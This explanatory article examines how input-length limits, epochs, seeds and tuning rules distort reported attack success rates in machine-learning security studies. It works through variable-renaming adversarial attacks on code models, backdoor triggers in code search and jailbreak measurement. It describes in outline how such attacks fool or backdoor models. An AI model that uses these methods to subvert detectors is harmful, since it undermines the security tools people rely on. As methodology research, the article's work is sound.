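# How input length and training settings change the results of machine-learning security experiments

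## What a security experiment measures and what can distort it

Machine-learning security is the study of how people can deliberately make trained models fail, and how to stop them. Much of its evidence comes from experiments that report a percentage. For example, an attack might fool a model on half of the inputs, and a defence might reduce that to a fifth. These percentages depend partly on the experimenter's choices, such as how much of each input the model reads and how long it trains, though readers often attribute them to the attack or defence alone. Such choices are called hyper-parameters, which are settings that a person chooses before training or attack and that the model does not learn from data.

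### The parts of an experiment

An experiment needs a victim model (the trained model under attack), an attack, a test set of inputs that the model did not train on, and a score. Many experiments add a defence and compare the scores with and without it.

Some models label pieces of source code as vulnerable or safe. An attacker can rename variables in a vulnerable function, which doesn't change what the program does, until the model labels the function safe. The altered function is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, ran five attacks on three models of code. Four of the attacks rename variables and other identifiers, and one rewrites the code's style. Average success ranged from 12% for the weakest attack to 58% for the strongest.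 An attacker who can alter the training data may also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

Models of text and code read their input as tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. A long variable name may take up three or four tokens. The experimenter sets a maximum input length in tokens, and truncation cuts off whatever exceeds it. Evertz, Risse and colleagues found in *Chasing Shadows* (2025) that a limit of 512 tokens would truncate about half of the vulnerable functions in three widely used datasets.

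To make a victim model, most researchers start with a model that has already learned general patterns from a large collection of text or code. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for the task. One pass over that dataset is an epoch. Training updates the model after each small group of examples, and the number of examples in a group is the batch size. With 20,000 examples and a batch size of 32, an epoch has 625 updates; a batch size of 64 roughly halves that. So an experimenter who changes the batch size but keeps the same number of epochs also changes the number of updates.

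The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds usually produce slightly different models, so a small difference between the results of two single runs may come from the seeds alone.

### Internal validity and confounding

Internal validity is the degree to which a measured difference is caused by the thing under study and not by some other difference in the experiment. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give the idea a formula. They write ψ for the training recipe, which covers everything about training that the experimenter controls (architecture, data, seeds and so on), *a* for a change to that recipe, and *y* for the outcome. The effect of the change is

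τ = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

Here *y*(∅) is the outcome without the change, and E is an average over the remaining randomness. In a security experiment, *y* might be the attack's success rate, and *a* might be a new way of training the victim. Both terms must use the same ψ, because if anything in the recipe other than *a* differs between the two runs, their difference no longer estimates τ.

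Suppose a laboratory compares an old model design that reads up to 512 tokens of each function with a new one that reads up to 256. The same variable-renaming attack succeeds on 50% of functions against the old model and 40% against the new. Renaming a variable that occurs only after the 256th token cannot change the new model's output, so the attacker has fewer variables to work with. Truncation could also make the attack easier by leaving the model less evidence for the right answer. The new design may therefore account for all of the ten-point gap or none of it, or may even be weaker than the old one. Confounding occurs when another difference accompanies the one under study and the results cannot separate their effects. Running the new design at 512 tokens would help separate them here. If the attack then succeeded on 50% of functions, the new design would offer no more protection than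 the old one at that length.

Input size can affect results by itself. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which varied the number of input values while keeping the content the same. The smallest distortion that achieved a fixed success rate fell as the resolution rose. Comparing a high-resolution model with a low-resolution model of a different design would therefore mix the effect of resolution with the effect of design.

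*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lists input length and the number of training epochs as threats to internal validity. A study that lacks internal validity can still describe what happened in its own runs, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says of trials with human participants, but it cannot support a claim about what caused the results.

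### External and construct validity

External validity is the extent to which a result holds elsewhere, such as with another model, dataset or length limit. A carefully controlled comparison at 256 tokens can be internally valid and still predict results at 1,024 poorly. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) lists tuning, the seed, hardware and the choice of datasets among the factors known to change machine-learning results. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security. In 34 of them, they found or suspected, at least in part, claims that extended beyond the tested models without enough evidence.

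Construct validity asks whether the score measures the right thing. Jailbreaks make the difficulty plain. A jailbreak is a way of getting a language model to comply with a request that it should refuse, and a judge, either a person or a program, decides whether each attempt worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what a fallible judge does to the score. If α is the true probability of success, then on average

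measured success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. Working backwards, the judge must have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other. A gap of 14 points appears between two systems that are equally safe.

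The test items can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study and judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them.

König and colleagues add statistical validity, which concerns whether there are enough runs and inputs to trust the estimate. Seeds mostly fall under this heading.

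### The scores

Let *N* be the number of test inputs, *C* the number that the victim classifies correctly before any attack, and *F* the number of those *C* inputs that the attack turns into errors. Then:

- clean accuracy = *C* / *N*
- attack success rate (ASR) = *F* / *C*
- robust accuracy = (*C* − *F*) / *N* = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

ASR for adversarial examples usually counts only the inputs that the victim model first got right, because an attack cannot spoil an answer that is already wrong. Du and colleagues skip the other inputs "to mitigate the effect of model performance", and describe this as common practice. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies the same rule to images. For some attacks only the altered images were available, so the study approximated the ASR by using a similar dataset in place of the missing clean images. Across 36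 models and 19 attacks, the approximated ASR was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, because some images that the models had got wrong became right under attack and hid part of the damage.

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. Finding the true figure would require checking every permitted change to the input, which is generally intractable. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that any real attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that a stronger attack gives a lower, tighter bound.

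Robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy, so it mixes how good the model was with how easily it breaks. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, prefer ASR for this reason. But ASR also depends on clean accuracy, through its denominator. As a hypothetical example, suppose an experimenter trains the same victim under two settings, A and B, and attacks it on the same 1,000 inputs.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
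|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 600 | 700 |
| Turned wrong by the attack | 300 | 385 |
| Still right | 300 | 315 |
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| ASR | 50% | 55% |
| Robust accuracy | 30% | 31.5% |

Setting A is safer by ASR, but setting B is safer by robust accuracy. This can happen if, for example, the victim model under B correctly classifies the same 600 inputs as under A, plus 100 more, and the attack flips the same 300 of the shared 600. The attack must then have flipped 85 of the 100 additional inputs. The model may only just manage to classify these inputs correctly, so a small change is enough to flip them. On the 600 shared inputs, the ASR is 50% under both settings. B's higher ASR therefore comes entirely from the additional inputs that the model classifies correctly because of better training.

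Both scores are valid. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the system still gets right under attack, and ASR is the share of otherwise correct answers that the attack makes wrong. An author who reports only one of them is choosing which system looks better, perhaps without noticing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises reporting clean accuracy as well, because a defence that badly damages ordinary performance may be of little use. Readers can then calculate whichever of the other two scores is missing.

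That works only if the reader knows how the study defined ASR, and definitions vary. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the successful attacks by all samples and treats the result as equivalent to robust accuracy. The two are equivalent only if clean accuracy is fixed or if errors made before the attack count as successes. In the example above, dividing by all samples gives 30% for A and 38.5% for B when only flipped inputs count as successes. Djilani and colleagues count every input whose predicted label changes, including inputs that were already misclassified. For jailbreaks, there is usually no correct answer to start from, and the denominator is the set of harmful requests.

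Clean accuracy varies widely between datasets. CodeBERT, a pre-trained model of code, reached 98.7% on the vulnerability data that Du and colleagues used, but about 64% on the data that Yang and colleagues used. An ASR for CodeBERT on vulnerability detection can therefore describe nearly all of one test set but less than two thirds of another.

### Whose setting is it?

It helps to sort settings by whose they are, because that largely decides which part of the score they move.

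The victim's settings include the maximum input length, the number of epochs, the batch size, the seed, the exact version of the model and its numerical precision. They change the model under attack, so both *C* and *F* can change. The effects can be large. Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to extract a secret key from each of several language models. Against one distribution of CodeLlama, a model for code, 18% of the attempts succeeded at full precision and 70% after compression to 2 bits per parameter.

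The attacker's settings include the size of the permitted change, the number of search steps and the number of candidate replacements for each variable. Du and colleagues gave one of their attacks 100 steps and 30 candidates, and note that larger values make the attack more likely to succeed but slower. When the victim is already trained, these settings change *F* but not *C*. In a poisoning attack, however, the share of training examples that the attacker alters also affects the victim. The defender also has settings, such as how suspicious an input must look before the system refuses to classify it. A strict threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs, so it can lower clean accuracy.

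Evaluation settings determine which inputs are eligible, which judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and how many tries the attacker gets for each input. Changing these settings can change the score even when the model and the attack stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreak scored 0.89 and another scored 0.31. The experimenters had sampled 392 answers per request for the first jailbreak and chosen the most promising one, but had sampled only one answer per request for the second. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time.

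Settings from different groups also interact. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly two Llama 2 chat models choose their next token, which is controlled mainly by a setting called temperature. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 configurations. The success rate per answer stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. More randomness had raised the chance of success for many requests from almost zero to a small value, and a small chance grows quickly with repeated tries. For example, a 5% chance per answer becomes about a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 answers. An experimenter who sampled only one answer per request would have concluded that temperature hardly matters over most of its range.

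## Choosing a rule for a fair comparison

Anyone who compares two victim models has to choose a batch size, a number of epochs and perhaps a dozen other settings for each. There are three main rules for choosing them. Under equal values, every model gets the same settings. Under authors' values, each model gets the settings its developers recommend. Under equal tuning, each model gets the same tuning budget, which is the number of settings the experimenter may try, or the computing time they may use, to find good ones.

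The rules can lead to different conclusions about the same two models. In the made-up results below, an experimenter fine-tunes models P and Q for two, five or ten epochs and then attacks them. Validation accuracy is clean accuracy on data reserved for choosing settings, separate from the training and test data.

| Epochs | P: validation accuracy | P: ASR | Q: validation accuracy | Q: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
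| 2 | 88% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 46% | 86% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 52% | 90% | 41% |

The following comparisons disagree about which model is safer, but all their figures are correct because they measure different things. P looks safer by ten points when both models are trained for two epochs, but Q looks safer by eleven when both are trained for ten. Suppose that P's developers tried all three values and recommend five epochs, while Q's developers tried only two epochs and recommend that. With these recommended values, the ASR is 46% for P and 50% for Q, so P looks safer. An experimenter who tries all three values on both models and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy for each gets 46% for P and 41% for Q, so Q looks safer.

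### Equal values

Equal values suit the question of how models differ under one exact training configuration. In the formula from König and colleagues, the recipe ψ is then the same in both terms. The rule takes little compute and is easy for readers to check. It works best when the two runs share nearly everything, for example when an experimenter trains one architecture with and without a defence, because values that suit one run then probably suit the other.

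Different architectures are harder to compare fairly, because the shared values may favour one model. Experimenters often take those values from earlier work on one of the models being compared. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) introduced GraphCodeBERT, a model that reads code together with a graph of where each variable's value comes from. To test it on translating Java into C#, they fine-tuned several pre-trained models with the same settings, which they had tuned on validation data. If they tuned those settings on GraphCodeBERT alone, the other models were fine-tuned with values chosen for a competitor.

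The same input limit, such as 512 tokens, can also cover different amounts of code in two models that split text differently.

### Authors' values

Running each model with the settings its authors chose suits a researcher who wants to know which model is easier to attack when users download it and follow its instructions. This rule protects the researcher from the charge of weakening a rival model with unusual settings. It also lets readers compare clean accuracy with published figures.

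The main weakness of this rule is that developers put different amounts of effort into tuning. One team may have searched for weeks while another kept the defaults, and any benefit from that search is then attributed to the first team's model. Developers also tend to choose settings for clean performance, and the most accurate version of a model may not be the hardest to attack. For example, Model P has its best validation accuracy at five epochs but its lowest ASR at two.

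A model often has no single set of recommended training settings. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT for four tasks. For code search and for detecting clones (pairs of functions that do the same thing), they used a learning rate of 0.00002, with batch sizes of 32 and 16 respectively. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. For translation and bug fixing, they used a learning rate of 0.0001, which is five times as high. Someone who wants to use GraphCodeBERT to predict vulnerabilities, which is not among the four tasks, has to guess which settings to use. On every task, Guo and colleagues also used early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving. Their recommendation therefore includes a stopping rule, and the number of epochs will vary with the data.

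The effort developers put in before fine-tuning is even harder to equalise. Guo and colleagues started GraphCodeBERT from the released parameters of CodeBERT and trained it on 200,000 further batches of 1,024 examples, which took about 83 hours on 32 graphics processors. If GraphCodeBERT is easier or harder to attack than CodeBERT, the cause could be the graph or the extra training, and no rule about fine-tuning can separate the two.

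### Equal tuning

Equal tuning suits experiments that compare what each model can do with the same tuning effort. It comes closest to a fair test of two designs, but the experimenter has to define "the same effort". For example, ten hours of computing allow ten trials of a model that trains in one hour, but only four of a model that takes two and a half hours.

The result also depends on the range searched, and a different range can even reverse a ranking. If the experimenter in the made-up example had stopped at five epochs, the tuned result would have been 46% for P and 45% for Q, and Q's lead would have shrunk from five points to one.

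The comparison also depends on the goal of the search. If the experimenter had looked for the lowest ASR instead of the highest accuracy, P would have scored 40% at two epochs and Q 41% at ten, putting P narrowly ahead. This search needs its own set of attacked validation inputs, because picking the lowest ASR on the test inputs makes the result look better than it is. Equal tuning also takes a lot of compute, since every trial requires fine-tuning another victim and, if the search uses ASR, running another round of attacks.

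### The ALERT study

Yang and colleagues had to settle these questions for two models and two attacks. Their own attack, ALERT, renames local variables in code until the victim model changes its answer. A pre-trained model proposes names that fit the surrounding code, and ALERT keeps the 30 closest in meaning to the original name. It starts with the variables that contribute most to the victim model's confidence in the right answer and picks the replacements that reduce that confidence the most. If this greedy search fails, ALERT uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters sets of replacements over many rounds.

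The baseline was an older attack called MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier). It picks variables and new names at random, then accepts or rejects each replacement according to its effect on the victim. MHM takes its names from a large fixed list, so it can turn `buffer` into `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Four experienced programmers rated how natural the new names looked in 100 short functions, giving ALERT's names close to 4 out of 5 and MHM's around 2. For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues therefore used a version called MHM-NS, which is restricted to ALERT's candidate names. Because both attacks had the same names available, the comparison tests how well each one searches.

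The victim models were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, each fine-tuned for three tasks. Vulnerability prediction used C functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and Qemu. Clone detection used pairs of Java methods, half of them true clones. Authorship attribution involved identifying which of 70 entrants to a Google programming contest had written a Python file. The ASR excludes test items that have no local variable or that the victim model already misclassified.

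| Task and size of test set | Victim | Clean accuracy | ASR of MHM-NS | ASR of greedy search alone | ASR of full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction (2,732 functions) | CodeBERT | 63.76% | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 63.65% | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection (4,000 pairs) | CodeBERT | 96.97% | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 97.36% | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
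| Authorship attribution (132 files) | CodeBERT | 90.35% | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 89.48% | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

Each row compares the attacks on one victim. ALERT beats MHM-NS in all six rows, by 4.5 to 29.4 points. Which victim is easier to attack depends on the task. GraphCodeBERT is much easier than CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction and authorship attribution, but much harder on clone detection. ALERT's average ASR, 39% against CodeBERT and 49% against GraphCodeBERT, doesn't show this reversal.

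The authorship results are based on few files. Each of the six rates corresponds to a whole number of files out of 109, so one file changes a rate by almost a percentage point. ALERT's gap between the two victims is 28 files, which is too large for the choice of test files alone to explain. The training seed could explain part of a difference between the two models, because the study's code repository, *attack pretrain models of code*, by Yang, Shi and He, lists only one original victim for each model and task.

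### What the settings policy secured

Because Yang and colleagues saw input length and epochs as threats to internal validity, they set the maximum input length to 512 tokens for both models and kept the other settings from earlier papers. They also compared the models' clean accuracy with published figures. This policy mixes two rules, using equal values for input length and the earlier authors' values for the other settings.

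The mixture matters little for the comparison between attacks. ALERT and MHM-NS attacked the same six victim models, so a badly chosen number of epochs could not have given one attack an easier target than the other, though it could have changed the size of ALERT's lead.

The comparison between victim models depends far more on the choice of rule. The shared input length deals with truncation, at least in principle. The borrowed training settings make it less likely that either model was badly trained, but the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs can then differ between the models.

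Those settings are also less authoritative than they sound, because three of the six victims used settings published for a different task. The CodeBERT settings came from CodeXGLUE, a collection of benchmarks for models of code that covers vulnerability prediction and clone detection but not authorship attribution. The GraphCodeBERT settings came from Guo and colleagues, who tested clone detection but neither of the other two tasks. The authorship data also had no validation set, so Yang and colleagues would have had to set aside some of the training files to use early stopping as Guo and colleagues did.

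The accuracy check is weaker than it looks because the scores it compares come from very different data and could agree by coincidence. On clone detection, GraphCodeBERT scored 97.36%, which Yang and colleagues call almost the same as the 97.3% in the original paper. But Guo and colleagues trained on 901,724 pairs and tested on 416,328, while Yang and colleagues used a tenth as many training pairs and tested on 4,000, after balancing clones and non-clones. The check would probably still catch a model that had failed to learn the task.

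Even a like-for-like match would confirm only the clean accuracy. On vulnerability prediction, the two victims differ by 0.11 points in clean accuracy and by 23 points in ALERT's attack success rate. A victim can therefore closely match a published accuracy and still have a very different attack success rate from the model that produced it.

The same study includes a defence experiment that lacks an equal-values control. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each victim again on its original training data plus adversarial examples made from that data. They then tested the new models on the adversarial examples that ALERT had already found in the test set. Accuracy on those examples rose from 0% to 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT. The starting figure is 0% because the set contains only examples that had fooled the original victim. The missing control is a model given the same extra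 training on unaltered code, which would probably also get some of these examples right. The new models were less accurate on examples from MHM-NS, at 67.89% and 75.93%. None of these figures gives the ASR of a fresh attack on the new models.

### How many code tokens each model reads

Yang and colleagues chose 512 tokens so that CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT would receive the same number of tokens for the same piece of code. This figure is easy to interpret for CodeBERT, but GraphCodeBERT takes a longer sequence made of an optional comment, the code, and a list of variables from the data-flow graph, in that order. Each entry in the list is a node, and a variable that occurs four times in the code can supply four nodes. In their clone-detection experiments, Guo and colleagues set the maximum sequence length to 512 and the maximum number of nodes to 128.

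If the limit of 512 covers code and nodes together, a function with 128 nodes has room for at most 384 tokens of code, a quarter less than CodeBERT could read. If the nodes come on top of the 512, both models can read the same amount of code. Yang and colleagues give only the figure 512, which fits either reading. The main page of *attack pretrain models of code* gives no length settings and refers users to separate instructions for each model. The shared limit was supposed to ensure that both models could read the same amount of code, but this remains unconfirmed. A reviewer could check it by running both models' preparation code on the same functions and counting the code tokens left after truncation. For clone detection, the count should also show whether the limit applies to each function or to the pair.

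The answer makes no difference for short functions, which fit under either limit. It matters for long ones, which are common in vulnerability data.

Even with equal amounts of code, the attack would differ between the two victims. Renaming a variable changes only the code in CodeBERT's input, but it changes both the code and the nodes in GraphCodeBERT's input. Yang and colleagues also say that ALERT takes its candidate names from the pre-trained model behind each victim, so it may have tried different names on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Either difference could contribute to the 23-point gap on vulnerability prediction. A cleaner test would attack both victims with one fixed list of names for each variable.

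### The cap on the baseline attack

The comparison between ALERT and MHM-NS depends mainly on the attackers' settings. For MHM, these are the number of candidates it samples in each iteration and the maximum number of iterations. According to Yang and colleagues, the original MHM paper suggests sampling 30 candidates but gives no standard value for the maximum number of iterations. MHM is slow because it queries the victim model many times in each iteration, so Yang and colleagues stopped it after 100 iterations.

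Capping a competing method's search to save time might put that method at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues justified their cap with a pilot run on 5% of the test data for vulnerability prediction, or about 137 functions. In that pilot, MHM found over 95% of its successful examples before the 100th iteration. Judging by the clean accuracy and ASR in the main results, there were probably only a few dozen successes. The pilot also covered only one of the three tasks and used test data, when validation data would have been a cleaner choice.

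Still, the cap is very unlikely to explain ALERT's lead. If the cap made MHM-NS miss 5% of its possible successes against CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction, removing it would raise the attack's ASR from 35.7% to about 37.5%, far below ALERT's 53.6%. The two attacks are closest in relative terms against CodeBERT on clone detection, where the cap would have to hide 28% of MHM-NS's possible successes to explain the whole gap. The pilot didn't include clone detection, so a loss of that size is possible, but the pilot gave no evidence of one.

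The number of queries supports the same conclusion. At 30 candidates in each of 100 iterations, MHM can test about 3,000 altered versions of a function. ALERT's limit depends on the number of variables in the function. Its genetic search makes 64 new versions per round and runs five rounds per variable, with a minimum of ten rounds. A function with 20 variables therefore allows up to 6,400 versions, which is more than MHM can test. ALERT still used about half as many queries as MHM-NS, because it often succeeded early. The greedy search alone used 83% fewer queries than MHM-NS and still had a higher ASR in every row. In a sample log from the repository, both attacks fool the victim on the same function, ALERT after 148 queries and MHM-NS after 713.

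### Two other policies

To compare attacks fairly, Du and colleagues used the same value for settings the attacks had in common. All four renaming attacks, for example, could choose from 30 candidates. They also removed the usual limit on how many identifiers one of these attacks, ACCENT, may rename. Otherwise they mostly followed the original papers. They credit MHM's 100 iterations to the MHM paper, but Yang and colleagues say that paper contains no such standard. One of the two accounts must be wrong, and a shortcut from the ALERT study may since have been mistaken for an original setting.

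The attackers had the same number of candidates but made very different numbers of queries. MHM averaged 1,614 queries per program and succeeded on 58% of programs. WIR-Random, which also picks new names at random but tries each identifier only once, averaged 213 queries and succeeded on 39%. If both had been limited to a few hundred queries, WIR-Random might well have succeeded on more programs than MHM.

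Du and colleagues also ranked MHM and ALERT in the opposite order from Yang and colleagues. Against CodeBERT on clone detection, Du and colleagues measured an ASR of 47% for MHM and 14% for ALERT, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 20% for MHM-NS and 28% for ALERT. Much of the reversal is probably because only Du and colleagues let MHM use its own random names. They compared the attacks as published, whereas Yang and colleagues compared search methods that must use natural names.

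The names cannot explain why ALERT scored 14% in one study and 28% in the other. Du and colleagues reused the filtered clone data from the ALERT study, attacked the same pre-trained model and reported the same candidate and iteration limits for ALERT. However, the victim models came from separate training runs and may have had different input lengths. Yang and colleagues raised the length above the CodeXGLUE value, while Du and colleagues say that they fine-tuned their models as earlier studies had. Neither figure is a fixed property of ALERT, and it is unknown which difference halved the ASR.

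Other studies report using different settings for the models they attack. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked models that find code to match a written query. Their attack, BadCode, adds a short trigger to function or variable names in training examples whose descriptions contain a chosen word, such as "file". After training, code with the trigger ranks higher in the results whenever a query contains that word. They fine-tuned CodeBERT for four epochs and CodeT5, another pre-trained model of code, for one, and they don't explain the difference in their description of the set-up.

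Sun and colleagues measured how far the attack moved a piece of code that had originally ranked halfway down the results. They gave its final position as a percentage of the whole list, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. With one fixed trigger, the code moved to the top 13% in CodeBERT and the top 9% in CodeT5, averaged over three chosen words. This comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of training length, because CodeBERT went through the poisoned examples four times and CodeT5 only once, so it doesn't show that CodeT5 is easier to backdoor. When the attack used a mixture of triggers for the word "file", CodeBERT was affected more.

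The unequal epochs don't weaken the paper's main claim that BadCode works better than an earlier attack that inserts lines of logging code, because for each model and chosen word, Sun and colleagues trained the victims of both attacks for the same number of epochs. With a fixed trigger, BadCode did better in all six cases and moved the code to the top 11% on average, compared with the top 28% for the earlier attack. They also assume that the attacker cannot control training, so it makes sense to train each model as an ordinary user would.

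### Matching the rule to the claim

All three studies combine the rules, and each combination supports some claims better than others, so it is easier to choose the claim first and then the settings.

| Claim | Rule | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A defence or training method lowers ASR | Equal values for everything else, including the amount of extra training | Whether the shared values suit both versions |
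| One attack searches better than another | The same victims, candidate names and query limit for both attacks | Whether either attack was still finding successes when it reached the limit |
| One attack, as published, is stronger than another | The same victims, with authors' values for each attack | How many queries each attack used, and where its settings came from |
| An attack works on several models, with no ranking of the models | Authors' values for each model | Whether each model reached a normal clean accuracy on comparable data |
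| One released model is easier to attack than another | Authors' values for each model, with the same attack | Whether recommended settings exist for the task, and how much tuning lay behind them |
| One model design is more robust than another | Equal tuning, after comparable pre-training | The range searched, the goal of the search and the unit of the budget |
| One model is safer within a system's fixed limits | Equal values for the fixed limits and equal tuning for the rest | Whether each model really receives the same amount of input |

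## Setting the maximum input length

A limit of 512 tokens leaves a 300-token function whole but removes most of a 3,000-token one. Truncation usually drops the end of the code, and its effect on a security score depends on what that part contained.

### When the flaw lies past the limit

Evertz and colleagues describe a function from the database system PostgreSQL in which a multiplication can produce a number too large for a 32-bit machine. The program may then write past the end of a block of memory. The multiplication comes 692 tokens into the function, so a model with a limit of 512 tokens never receives it, but the dataset still labels the function vulnerable. The experimenter therefore counts "safe" as an error, although the model's input did not contain the flaw, and counts "vulnerable" as correct, although that answer must rest on something else, such as the function's length or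 style.

The ASR also includes functions that the model classified correctly by luck in this way. When an attack changes one of these predictions, it shows that the prediction was weak, not that the attack hid a flaw the model had detected.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, counted how often truncation makes labels contradict each other. They used PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions that pairs many vulnerable functions with their fixed versions. In 1,473 of 5,480 pairs (27%), the two versions looked identical after truncation but had opposite labels. A model has to give both versions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Even an otherwise perfect detector could classify only 86.6% of the functions in the 5,480 pairs correctly. In training, the pairs that look identical act as mislabelled examples, which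 Li and colleagues describe as unintentional data poisoning.

Truncation is most likely to remove the flaw in long functions. A limit of 512 tokens leaves room for 510 tokens of code, because two special tokens mark the start and end. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) checked where the fixes in PrimeVul's training set fell relative to that cutoff. In vulnerable functions longer than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lay entirely past it. The position of a fix is only a rough guide to the position of the flaw, since a developer may add a check some distance before the dangerous line.

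### When the trigger lies past the limit

A backdoor can only work if the model receives the trigger. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) distinguishes triggers in function or variable names from triggers made of dead code, which has no effect on what the program does. A trigger in the function's name comes near the start, so it survives almost any limit. Dead code can go anywhere. If an attacker inserts it at a random point in a function of *L* tokens, and the model reads only the first *M*, truncation removes it with a probability of about 1 − *M*/*L*, which is one half for a 1,024-token function and a limit of 512.

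Three quantities determine how much this lowers the measured ASR:

- *h* is the share of test inputs whose trigger lies past the limit.
- *s* is the success rate when the model receives the trigger.
- *f* is the false trigger rate, which is how often the model gives the attacker's chosen output without receiving the trigger.

A share 1 − *h* of the inputs succeeds at rate *s*, and the remaining share *h* succeeds only at rate *f*, so

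measured ASR = (1 − *h*)*s* + *hf*

Suppose that *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.001. If truncation removes 30% of the triggers, the measured ASR is 66.5%. If it removes 5%, the measured ASR is 90.3%. Two laboratories could therefore report results almost 24 points apart for equally effective backdoors, only because one used a shorter limit. A reader who knows *h* and *f* can rearrange the formula to recover *s*:

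*s* = (measured ASR − *hf*) / (1 − *h*)

A value of *f* near zero is realistic when the attacker wants an unusual output. But in vulnerability detection the attacker usually wants the answer "safe", and a model may give that answer to many truncated functions without any trigger. If *f* is 0.40, an *h* of 0.30 gives a measured ASR of 78.5%, and 12 of those points do not come from the backdoor. Experimenters can remove these points by counting only the functions that the victim classified correctly before the attack. A trigger past the limit leaves the model's input unchanged, so a correct answer stays correct and *f* is zero.

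The formula also assumes that *s* is the same for short and long inputs, which may not be true. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) discarded all examples longer than its 256-token limit, so truncation did not affect its results. Even so, the examples on which the attack succeeded averaged 77 tokens, while those on which it failed averaged 50. If longer functions are easier to attack for reasons other than truncation, an estimate of *s* from short functions will be too low for long ones.

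Truncation can also weaken the backdoor during training. Suppose an attacker alters 200 of 20,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 1%, and truncation removes the trigger from 60 of them. The model learns the backdoor from the remaining 140, an effective rate of 0.7%. If the attacker also changed the labels, the other 60 become ordinary mislabelled examples, which may lower clean accuracy and raise *f*. A short limit can therefore lower the measured ASR both by reducing *s* in training and by raising *h* in testing.

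### When a new name pushes code past the limit

Renaming a variable that occurs only past the limit doesn't change the model's input, but renaming one that occurs earlier can change how much of the code the model receives. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) points out that a single renaming alters every place where the variable appears, so any difference in length is repeated each time. If a variable occurs 20 times and its new name takes four tokens instead of one, the function grows by 60 tokens. A 500-token function would grow to 560 and lose about the last 50 tokens under a limit of 512. If the flaw was in those tokens, the victim model may classify the function as safe because the flaw is missing from its input, and the new name itself may have had no effect.

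An attacker could use this attack in practice if the target system has the same input limit. But its success is poor evidence that the model processes names incorrectly, and a higher limit would stop the attack.

Some attacks can benefit from truncation more than others. ALERT replaces each token of a name with one other token, so the new name usually stays about as long as the old one. The original MHM takes names of any length from a list. Part of MHM's advantage over ALERT in a given experiment could therefore come from truncation, even when both attack the same victim model.

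An experimenter can test whether an adversarial example succeeded because the new name pushed code past the maximum input length. For each successful example, they delete that code from the original function but keep the old name. If the victim model's answer still changes, the lost code is enough to explain the success. The experimenter can also prevent this loss by allowing only new names with the same number of tokens as the old ones.

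Extra length can also change a model's prediction when no code is cut off. Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions and padded the vulnerable version until it was as long as the fixed one, keeping every version within 510 tokens. When the padding was comments taken from real code, CodeBERT rated the padded function as more likely to be vulnerable than the unpadded original in 98% of pairs. With three other kinds of padding, including unused variables and comments made only of hyphens, this happened in 85% to 95% of pairs.

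On this evidence, the model's tendency to associate length with vulnerability makes it harder for an attack to disguise vulnerable code as safe by lengthening it, and easier for an attack to cause false alarms by lengthening safe code. A single ASR would combine results for the two kinds of attack. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) tests an attack that changes both code structure and names, and reports success rates for vulnerable and safe functions separately.

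### How many studies truncate their inputs

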